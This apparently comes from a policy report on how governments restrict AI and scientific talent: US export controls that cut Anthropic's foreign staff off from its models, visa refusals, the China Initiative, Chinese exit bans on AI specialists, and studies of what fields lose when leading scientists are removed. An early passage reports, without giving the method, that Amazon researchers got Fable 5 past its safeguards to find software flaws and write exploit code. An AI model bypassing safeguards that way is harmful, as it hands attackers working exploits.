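The licence requirement in the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 extended the idea of a deemed export to the use of finished AI models. As a result, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two models the company had released three days earlier.

Officials had already considered something similar. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show powerful new models to the government before release. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that early discussions of the order had included a ban on foreign nationals working on such models. The idea never reached a draft, which Just Security, citing The Information, attributes to industry objections.

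Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave foreign users nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

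The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Executives had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *What To Believe?*, citing the *New York Times*. Anthropic had no time to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

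Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq accepts that the concern about diversion had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But an ordinary deemed-export rule treats Canadians and Russians differently, and Lutnick's order excluded both.

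The order did not exclude everyone born abroad. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* points out that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, counted as a US person because he has a green card, despite rumours that he could not use his own employer's models. Employees on temporary visas had no such protection. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that Anthropic's customers could also commit a deemed export if their foreign staff used a restricted model through an internal tool that passed on their requests.

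Anthropic's employees spent the following week trying to find out what had happened. Some first heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. More than 150 experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15.

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for Anthropic's own foreign staff, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable, which has more safeguards than Mythos, stayed restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos but not Fable.

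The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. The department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

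The restrictions on Anthropic's foreign staff lasted two weeks for Mythos and eighteen days for Fable, and the company's other models stayed available. That was too short to show whether a leading laboratory can manage without its foreign researchers. The order may do more damage to recruitment, since a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London must now consider that a letter could end their access to the work overnight. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the problem to export control law, which is meant for things that cross borders, whereas a model's weights can stay in the United States while people all over the world use it.

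### Visas and Zifan Wang's move to London

A visa refusal goes further than an access rule because it keeps a person away from the whole American field. Presidential Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020 and the Biden administration kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers on student or exchange visas if they have worked or studied at an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. A consular officer can refuse applicants because of their link to such an organisation, without showing that they did military research. The proclamation does not apply to undergraduates. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

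Policy towards other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

American officials refused Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta, the visa stamp he needed to return to the United States after visiting family and friends in China, according to NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. Wang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years. The proclamation cannot explain the refusal, because he had an O-1 visa, a category for people of extraordinary ability. NDTV gives no reason for it. American law allows officials to turn away anyone they reasonably believe is coming to break export laws, but nothing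 public shows that they suspected Wang of this.

Wang moved to London and said he looked forward to meeting people there who work on AI and AI safety. The American field lost a researcher it had trained to the British field, and China gained nothing, as far as anyone knows. The result might have been different if Britain had also refused him.

### Qian Xuesen

The standard warning against exclusion is the story of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile programme after the United States drove him out. Iris Chang tells it in her biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). Qian came from China in 1935 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

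In June 1950 the army withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI suspected he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. Without a clearance he could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. An immigration hearing then found that he had been a party member and ordered his deportation, although nobody ever charged him with spying.

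Officials feared what Qian could do for China, so instead of carrying out the deportation order they kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years while his knowledge of American weapons went out of date. He left in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats negotiated over the return of each other's citizens. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, later called the affair the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

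In October 1956 China opened its first missile research academy, with Qian as director. He had urged the leadership to put missiles ahead of combat aircraft, and he taught the first recruits, most of whom had never seen a missile. Chinese engineers launched their own copy of a Soviet rocket in 1960 and successfully tested a missile of their own design in 1964. China launched its first satellite in 1970.

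Much of this would probably have happened without Qian. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), date the decision to develop nuclear weapons to January 1955, eight months before Qian sailed, and a country with nuclear weapons had an obvious use for missiles. The Soviet Union supplied rockets, drawings and engineers until 1960. China also had Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Liang Shoupan and Huang Weilu, who led the design of its early missiles and rockets. All four had studied in the United States or Britain and gone home in the 1940s.

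Qian's own contribution was harder to replace, because he had helped to build a large rocket laboratory, knew how to organise one, and had enough standing to persuade generals and ministers. His return therefore probably saved China time, perhaps years, but did not determine whether it would have missiles. The American loss is easier to establish, because the United States stopped a leading rocket scientist from working when he wanted to stay.

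The five-year wait did not reduce his ability to run a laboratory, though it did limit what he could tell China about particular weapons, if officials were right that his knowledge would age.

### The measured effects of the China Initiative

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, affected enough people for researchers to measure what exclusion does to a whole field. It officially targeted conduct, namely economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged university scientists with failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding. *MIT Technology Review* found in December 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still pending. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the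 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a month before it ended the programme.

Many scientists who had not been accused of anything also became afraid. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey had no comparison group, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond.

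Scientists who consider leaving may not leave, so the same researchers also traced actual moves through the addresses on scientific papers. They counted about 900 scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share moving to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. Departures had been rising well before 2018, Chinese universities were improving, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years, so the initiative can explain only part of the increase.

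*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, examines a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which began asking universities about scientists' foreign ties in 2018. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists and that 103 of them had lost their jobs, mostly without any criminal charge. Jia and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners in other countries. The output of those with Chinese partners fell relative to that of the others, especially when influential papers were given more weight. The fall was larger in fields where American and Chinese scientists had worked together most. Since both groups had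 foreign partners, a general decline in international work cannot easily explain the difference.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compared researchers in China who had previously written papers with Americans to those who had written papers with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the first group worked less with Americans and turned to other co-authors. The average quality of their papers fell, and the most productive researchers suffered most. Finding new co-authors is a form of adaptation, but it is not decentralisation, which depends on who directs the research.

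*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), a broader study by Robert Flynn and colleagues, found less damage in China. It used CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese scientists and students with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent, while the average productivity of researchers in China did not measurably change. This is compatible with the results of Aghion and colleagues, who studied Chinese researchers with American partners, a minority who had more to lose.

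These studies show that the campaign did harm, most clearly in the United States. They do not show whether its benefits outweighed that harm, because they cannot measure how many thefts the fear of prosecution prevented.

### Weighing theft against lost talent

The security case for exclusion rests on the damage one insider can do. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, took Google's chip secrets while he worked there. An employee of an AI laboratory may have access to model weights that are very expensive to produce and fit on a few disks. Someone with family in China may also come under pressure that no background check would reveal. A laboratory can hire an excluded researcher later, but it cannot undo a theft.

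Nationality is a crude way to find such people. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped Ding, but it would have let through Peter Williams, the Australian who sold an American contractor's hacking tools to a Russian broker. It would also exclude many honest people. If a laboratory employs 200 Chinese nationals and one of them will steal from it, excluding them all prevents one theft but also removes 199 honest researchers. On these invented figures, exclusion is worthwhile only if the theft would do more than 199 times as much harm as the loss of one honest researcher. That might be true for people who can copy the weights of a leading model, but it is very unlikely for someone who improves a customer-service product. Screening by level of access therefore makes more sense than a ban by nationality.

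The case for exclusion weakens further if some of the 199 go to a rival. According to Just Security, CSET found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Beijing recruits such people through programmes such as Qiming, and its exit controls on AI specialists suggest that it values them highly. Stolen files become outdated, but a researcher who moves permanently brings tacit knowledge and keeps producing new work, much as Qian did.

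Defenders of exclusion can fairly reply that some foreign researchers will go home anyway with what they have learned, and that keeping them out of sensitive work from the start limits what they can take. But this supports exclusion only at an early stage. A student refused a visa at 22 has no American secrets to take home. By 1950 Qian had spent fifteen years in the United States and knew how to build a rocket laboratory, and withdrawing his clearance could not remove that knowledge.

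## Exit bans: keeping AI experts at home

An exit ban forbids a person to leave a country. American officials in effect imposed one on Qian Xuesen for five years because of what he knew. Chinese officials now restrict the travel of some AI specialists for the same reason, but they also want these specialists to keep working.

### Why a state confines its own experts

Chinese courts and police have long used exit bans to stop debtors, suspects and witnesses from leaving the country to avoid a case. A government that bars a scientist from leaving may have no legal case, but it fears that the scientist will take a job abroad or tell foreign colleagues too much. Guarding files cannot prevent this, because scientists carry tacit knowledge with them. The government may also fear that a foreign state will arrest or question the scientist.

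Unlike someone being prosecuted, a researcher under an exit ban may face no accusation, and usually keeps the same job, salary and laboratory. The researcher does lose the chance to work for a foreign employer and some contact with foreign colleagues. The better the research, the stronger the government's reason to keep the researcher at home.

### From travel advice to the Manus case

In March 2025, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Chinese officials advised AI executives against travelling to the United States because the officials feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The story came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited unnamed sources and also described a fear that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Chinese officials believe this happened to Meng Wanzhou, the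 Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at America's request. The AI executives could still go, at least formally.

A year later, officials did not give two founders of Manus that choice. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In summer 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

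In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state economic planner, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel inside the country. Nobody had charged them at that point. Both articles rely on the *Financial Times*, which cited three unnamed people. It remains unclear whether the two men may now travel abroad.

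Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus that spring on national security grounds. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Manus told its users in August it was becoming independent again.

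The ban probably helped the investigators more than it protected know-how. Officials would need the two people's cooperation to reverse the sale, and the ban kept them within reach. But the core team had already moved to Singapore, and Meta had owned the company for months, long enough for engineers on both sides to learn from each other. They would keep that knowledge even if Meta returned the shares and Manus deleted the data.

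Moving to Singapore had protected Manus's founders less than they may have expected. Some of the company's affiliates were still registered in China, and the two men came when officials summoned them. Manus kept running while they were barred from leaving China, but this is weak evidence that it could have managed without them, since they could presumably still direct it by phone.

### Travel approvals for staff and families

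In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, even though they are not under investigation (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Previously, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

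The government had restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies for years before it extended the curbs to private firms. Officials also choose people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times' fuller version of the Bloomberg report. An engineer with rare experience of large training runs could therefore need approval to travel when their manager does not.

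In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the system to some relatives. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Officials had already notified several people, but it is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of everyone under restriction. Few of these relatives can know how to train a large model, so the requirement is more likely meant to ensure that researchers return to China from trips abroad.

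Both reports come from Bloomberg and rest on unnamed sources, so the September report does not independently confirm the one from May. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to its requests for comment on either. Without an official list or a count of refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the system covers dozens of people or thousands, or how often officials refuse.

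### Article 4 of Decree No. 841

The written rules are easier to examine. Premier Li Qiang signed a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, that took effect on September 15, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of Decree No. 841 concerns travel warnings, false applications and visa agencies, and it also provides for entry bans on foreigners under Chinese countermeasures. Article 4 lists the grounds on which officials may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation, gives them as follows:

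| What the citizen did | Who may impose the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a diplomatic mission or similar body verifies the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
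| Broke rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

AI researchers have most reason to worry about the ground concerning exports and technology. Officials must find that the person broke a rule and that this may endanger industrial or technological security. The text does not require a conviction or an earlier penalty, whereas a ban for document fraud can only follow administrative detention. The commerce ministry can apparently both decide that an engineer broke the rules and impose the ban. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that the ministry need not set an end date.

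Article 6 requires the department that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. The department may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Cases about sensitive technology are likely to involve national security often, so some people may first learn of a ban at the airport.

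The government justified the new grounds partly by pointing to people who go abroad and then transfer technology illegally, in an official explanation republished by Zhitongcaijing (2026). People can do this without carrying any files. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, advise Chinese companies to ask whether a conversation or remote access to a system could count as moving controlled technology across the border. American officials ask a similar question about deemed exports. The two lawyers also urge particular care when a core team relocates or a change of ownership takes technology abroad, which is roughly what happened at Manus.

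On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the proposal would not cover open-source technology or research already in the public domain. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the ministries invited comments until November 15, according to dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). If the government adopts the list, an engineer who explains a restricted training method to a foreign employer without a licence could face an exit ban under Article 4.

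### The written rule and the reported practice

Article 4 does not apply to a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule. Song and Guan conclude that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. But Bloomberg's sources describe a system that selects people for their strategic importance, without any accusation of wrongdoing.

An older law may explain how both can exist. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) bars citizens from leaving if State Council authorities decide that their departure may endanger national security or interests. The test is what might happen after a person leaves, so officials can stop an engineer who has done nothing wrong. The conditions in Article 4 therefore protect an engineer only if officials choose to act under that article. The Manus founders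 learned six months before Decree No. 841 took effect that they could not leave, so any formal order against them must have had another legal basis, possibly Article 12.

The travel approvals may be internal workplace rules rather than formal exit bans. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's internal approval from a ban that border officers enforce. If approvals for AI staff are internal, an engineer who left without permission might get through passport control and face the consequences at work. Article 12 is also an awkward basis for restricting families, because officials would have to decide that a child's holiday abroad may endanger national security.

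### Soviet refusals on secrecy grounds

The Soviet Union confined the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa much as China later confined the Manus founders. Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he went home for a visit in 1934, and the government refused to let him return (Lawrence Badash, *Kapitza, Rutherford, and the Kremlin*, 1985). It built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it. There he found that very cold liquid helium flows almost without friction, a discovery that later contributed to his Nobel Prize. On this problem at least, his old Cambridge laboratory kept up without him. Two of its researchers, Jack Allen and Donald Misener, reported the same effect in the same issue of *Nature* in January 1938.

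Most Soviet scientists who were refused exit on secrecy grounds fared worse. From the late 1960s, large numbers of Soviet Jews applied to emigrate, mainly to Israel. The visa office could refuse anyone who knew state secrets, and it often used this ground against scientists and engineers who had left classified work years before or said they had never done any. Officials usually gave no written explanation and set no date for the restriction to end. Applicants often lost their jobs.

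Alexander Lerner, a control theorist in Moscow, applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1971 but did not get out until 1988. In 1963 he and Vladimir Vapnik had published a pattern recognition method that later developed into the support vector machine, a standard tool of machine learning. Lerner lost his post after he applied, so the state kept him in the country for more than sixteen years without making proper use of his expertise.

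Scientists in Lerner's position organised seminars in private flats. Alexander Voronel started one in Moscow in 1972. When Voronel emigrated, the physicist Mark Azbel took over, as he recounts in his memoir *Refusenik* (1981). Viktor Brailovsky succeeded Azbel. The seminar continued after Voronel left because new leaders replaced him, which is not decentralisation. It helped its members keep up with their fields but could not replace a laboratory.

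Secrecy was often a pretext. *They Did Not Dwell Alone* (1997) traces Soviet Jewish emigration. Its author, Petrus Buwalda, was Dutch ambassador in Moscow, where his embassy issued Israel's visas because the Soviet Union had broken off relations with Israel. About 51,000 Jews left in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984, but the number of people who knew secrets cannot have changed that much in five years. Historians have explained the fall by factors that have little to do with protecting technology. Some point to worsening relations with Washington, while Laurie Salitan's *Politics and Nationality in Contemporary Soviet-Jewish Emigration* (1992) puts more weight on domestic politics.

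Unlike the Soviet refusals, China's reported approvals cover trips abroad by people who keep their jobs, and they apply to selected specialists in a country whose other citizens mostly travel freely. The closest similarity is that neither has a fixed end. Russia later set a limit in its 1996 law on leaving and entering the country, which normally restricts a secrecy ban to five years after the person last saw the secret material and never allows more than ten. Article 4 has no such limit in technology cases.

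### Whether confinement is worth its costs

Nobody has yet measured how China's travel controls affect AI research. The controls were only months old in late 2026, and travel statistics will be of little help. *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports more than 697 million border crossings in 2025, so several thousand cancelled trips would not be noticeable in the total. Bloomberg names weaker recruitment and earlier departure as risks but gives no figures for either.

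There is better evidence that know-how leaves with people. Ina Ganguli, in *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), studied Russian scientists who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. After the scientists arrived, American researchers cited their Soviet-era papers more often than comparable papers by others. If moving helps spread even published ideas, it probably does more to spread unwritten skills. An exit ban can therefore protect know-how even at firms like Alibaba and DeepSeek that publish their models' weights, because the weights do not reveal everything the engineers learned while training the models.

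Isolation also measurably reduces scientists' output. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the breakdown of scientific contact between enemy countries during and after the First World War. Scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals than those who had relied on research from home. But the breakdown also delayed foreign journals, whereas an engineer in Hangzhou under an exit ban can read a new American paper within hours. The ban mostly deprives the engineer of conversations, for example about failed experiments that were never published.

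DeepSeek's success suggests that a laboratory can do well with limited foreign experience. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of its researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. But about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and the study cannot show how much their colleagues learned from them.

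Even people who are allowed to travel could become more careful. Song and Guan recommend that companies set limits before each trip on what technical staff may discuss. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) predicts that Chinese firms will be more cautious about technology deals and that foreign partners will wait longer for them. The fear also reaches people with no obvious connection to technology. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who felt no panic until posts warning about September 15 filled social media.

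The controls may harm China most through their effect on people they do not yet cover. A Chinese doctoral student in London knows that success at home could one day mean losing the freedom to travel, and the easiest way to avoid this is to stay in London. Some Soviet citizens who hoped to emigrate avoided classified jobs for a similar reason. As an invented example, suppose China's travel approvals keep ten leading researchers a year from moving abroad, and 2,000 young Chinese researchers finish doctorates abroad each year, of whom 40 per cent normally return. If the share falls to 39 per cent, China loses 20 beginners to keep ten leaders, which is probably worthwhile, but if it falls to 30 per cent, China loses 200. Researchers could measure the real figures by comparing return rates in AI before and after May 2026 with those in fields that have no travel controls.

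A fixed term would discourage fewer students from returning to China, because they could work out what a return might involve. Officials would lose little by letting researchers travel freely after two or three years away from sensitive work, since specific training methods soon go out of date. The exceptions would be people like Qian, who can build and run a large laboratory.

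## What happens to research when leading scientists are removed

Any measure against individual researchers, from an asset freeze to an exit ban, achieves more if they are hard to replace quickly. Ordinary departures are a poor test of how replaceable scientists are, because scientists often leave laboratories already in decline. Economists have therefore looked for cases where scientists were lost for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. Some died early, the Nazi government dismissed others, and the First World War cut countries off from each other's laboratories.

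### The deaths of 452 eminent life scientists

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on American medical research. They identified 12,935 leading life scientists by criteria such as large grants, many citations and membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

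The researchers defined subfields by starting with each paper on which a scientist who died had been last author in the five years before death. (In the life sciences, the last author usually runs the laboratory.) An algorithm then found other articles on the same topic by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, ignoring citations and collaborations. Each set of related articles counted as one subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast spores from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led to 72 related articles. These subfields are small, averaging about 76 articles by the year of the death.

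The control subfields came from papers that were published in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a living star of similar age as last author. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such controls, including one on hepatitis C. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. They measured how the yearly number of papers changed after a star's death and subtracted the change in the controls. Subfields in both groups tended to shrink with age, so a "rise" in the results can mean that a subfield shrank more slowly than its controls.

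Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by about 8.5 per cent. The co-authors had produced only about 11 per cent of the papers, so their decline involved fewer papers than the increase among the others. In a subfield with 100 papers, those by co-authors would fall from 11 to about 9 and those by others would rise from 89 to about 97, increasing the total by roughly 5 per cent. The study's own estimate for all authors is almost the same, but too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimate also excludes the star's own papers, so it understates what a subfield lost if the star had written many of them.

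Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas, often from other fields. The increase was largest among the most cited papers. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations, but no more rarely cited ones. By the fifth year after the death, the extra papers fully made up for those the co-authors no longer wrote.

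The stars had seldom kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to compete with a dominant figure. In support of this, outsiders' papers increased much more where the star had been especially eminent. They increased less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, which suggests that a close group can keep outsiders out of a field after its leader has gone.

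A government that hoped to stop a field by removing its dominant figure could therefore get the opposite result, as newcomers arrive and write unusually influential papers. But the newcomers did not publish more overall. They moved their effort from other subjects, so the star's subfield recovered partly at the expense of its neighbours. Each subfield also lost only one leader from a narrow topic, while thousands of trained people worked on related topics, so we can't infer what would happen if a field lost its twenty best people in the same year.

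The earlier *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined the collaborators of 112 leading scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. This is much less than the later study's 20.7 per cent because it covers everything the collaborators published, not only papers in the dead scientist's subfields. Many collaborators probably changed subject and carried on. The losses depended more on how closely their ideas had matched the scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.

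### Three groups after the Nazi dismissals

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. More than 1,000 scientists had lost their posts by 1940, according to Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, an interview with the economist Fabian Waldinger. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen, then perhaps the best place in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematics professors. Waldinger used these differences to study the people and departments left behind.

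Doctoral students suffered badly when about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the resulting drop in the quality of some departments to measure how much good teachers matter. If a department's quality was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely departments differ), its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Students whose highly cited professors had to leave were hurt most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

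Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no similar harm among established colleagues, contrary to his expectation. Those who stayed published about as much as before, whether or not their university had lost people. Even the loss of a very distinguished scientist in the same department made no measurable difference.

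Yet whole departments declined for decades. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily. Waldinger told Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments" and that those departments were still doing substantially worse fifty years later.

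These results are compatible because the three groups needed different things from the people who left. An established professor already had a research programme, a reputation and contacts at other universities. A student had none of these and relied on a supervisor to suggest a problem, criticise attempts to solve it and write to editors and employers. A department needed to recruit new staff, and Waldinger found that the quality of hires fell sharply after it lost its star scientists. Perhaps the remaining professors could no longer recognise talent, or talented people no longer wanted to come.

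Most of the damage from the dismissals in Germany appeared after 1936. A count of the remaining professors' papers that year might have suggested that they could manage without their dismissed colleagues. Similarly, a laboratory that has survived sanctions for a year or two may still suffer damage later. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by only about 10 per cent after the Russian invasion, although 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical damage. About 5 per cent of the most productive scientists were already publishing from foreign institutions. If Waldinger's German results are a guide, their absence will affect Ukraine's next generation of scientists more than its current output.

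The comparison with bombing also needs qualifying, because German universities in the 1940s could replace most of what they had lost, while some research now depends on equipment that nobody can simply order. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, accept that laboratories can easily replace generic equipment but argue that markets fail to supply some of the other equipment scientists need. Losing equipment of this kind might harm the research that depends on it more than losing a scientist would.

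The dismissed scientists kept working, which matters for any government that wants to suppress a field rather than just weaken a rival's universities. Many went to Britain or the United States. A 2014 study by Petra Moser, Waldinger and others, reported by Clarivate, found that American patents rose by 31 per cent in the research fields of German chemists who had moved there. The newcomers seem to have achieved this partly by attracting other people to their subjects. The dismissals that ruined departments in Germany therefore strengthened the same fields in America. Qian Xuesen's departure later harmed the United States in much the same way.

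### The boycott after the First World War

A government can also leave scientists in their posts but cut their links with foreigners. The First World War cut these links for scientists on both sides. Afterwards, scientists from the Allied countries prolonged the separation by boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues, to punish them for supporting the war. The boycott lasted until 1926, according to VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*. At the 1913 Solvay Conference, a meeting of the world's leading physicists, nine of the 31 participants came from Germany and its future wartime allies. The organisers invited nobody from these countries in 1921 or 1924.

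Iaria and colleagues linked this isolation to lower scientific output and measured the size of the damage. Using lists of university scientists around the world and papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, they first checked that knowledge had stopped flowing. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Scientists still cited the enemy's pre-war papers about as often as before, so they were apparently unaware of the newer papers rather than omitting them out of patriotism.

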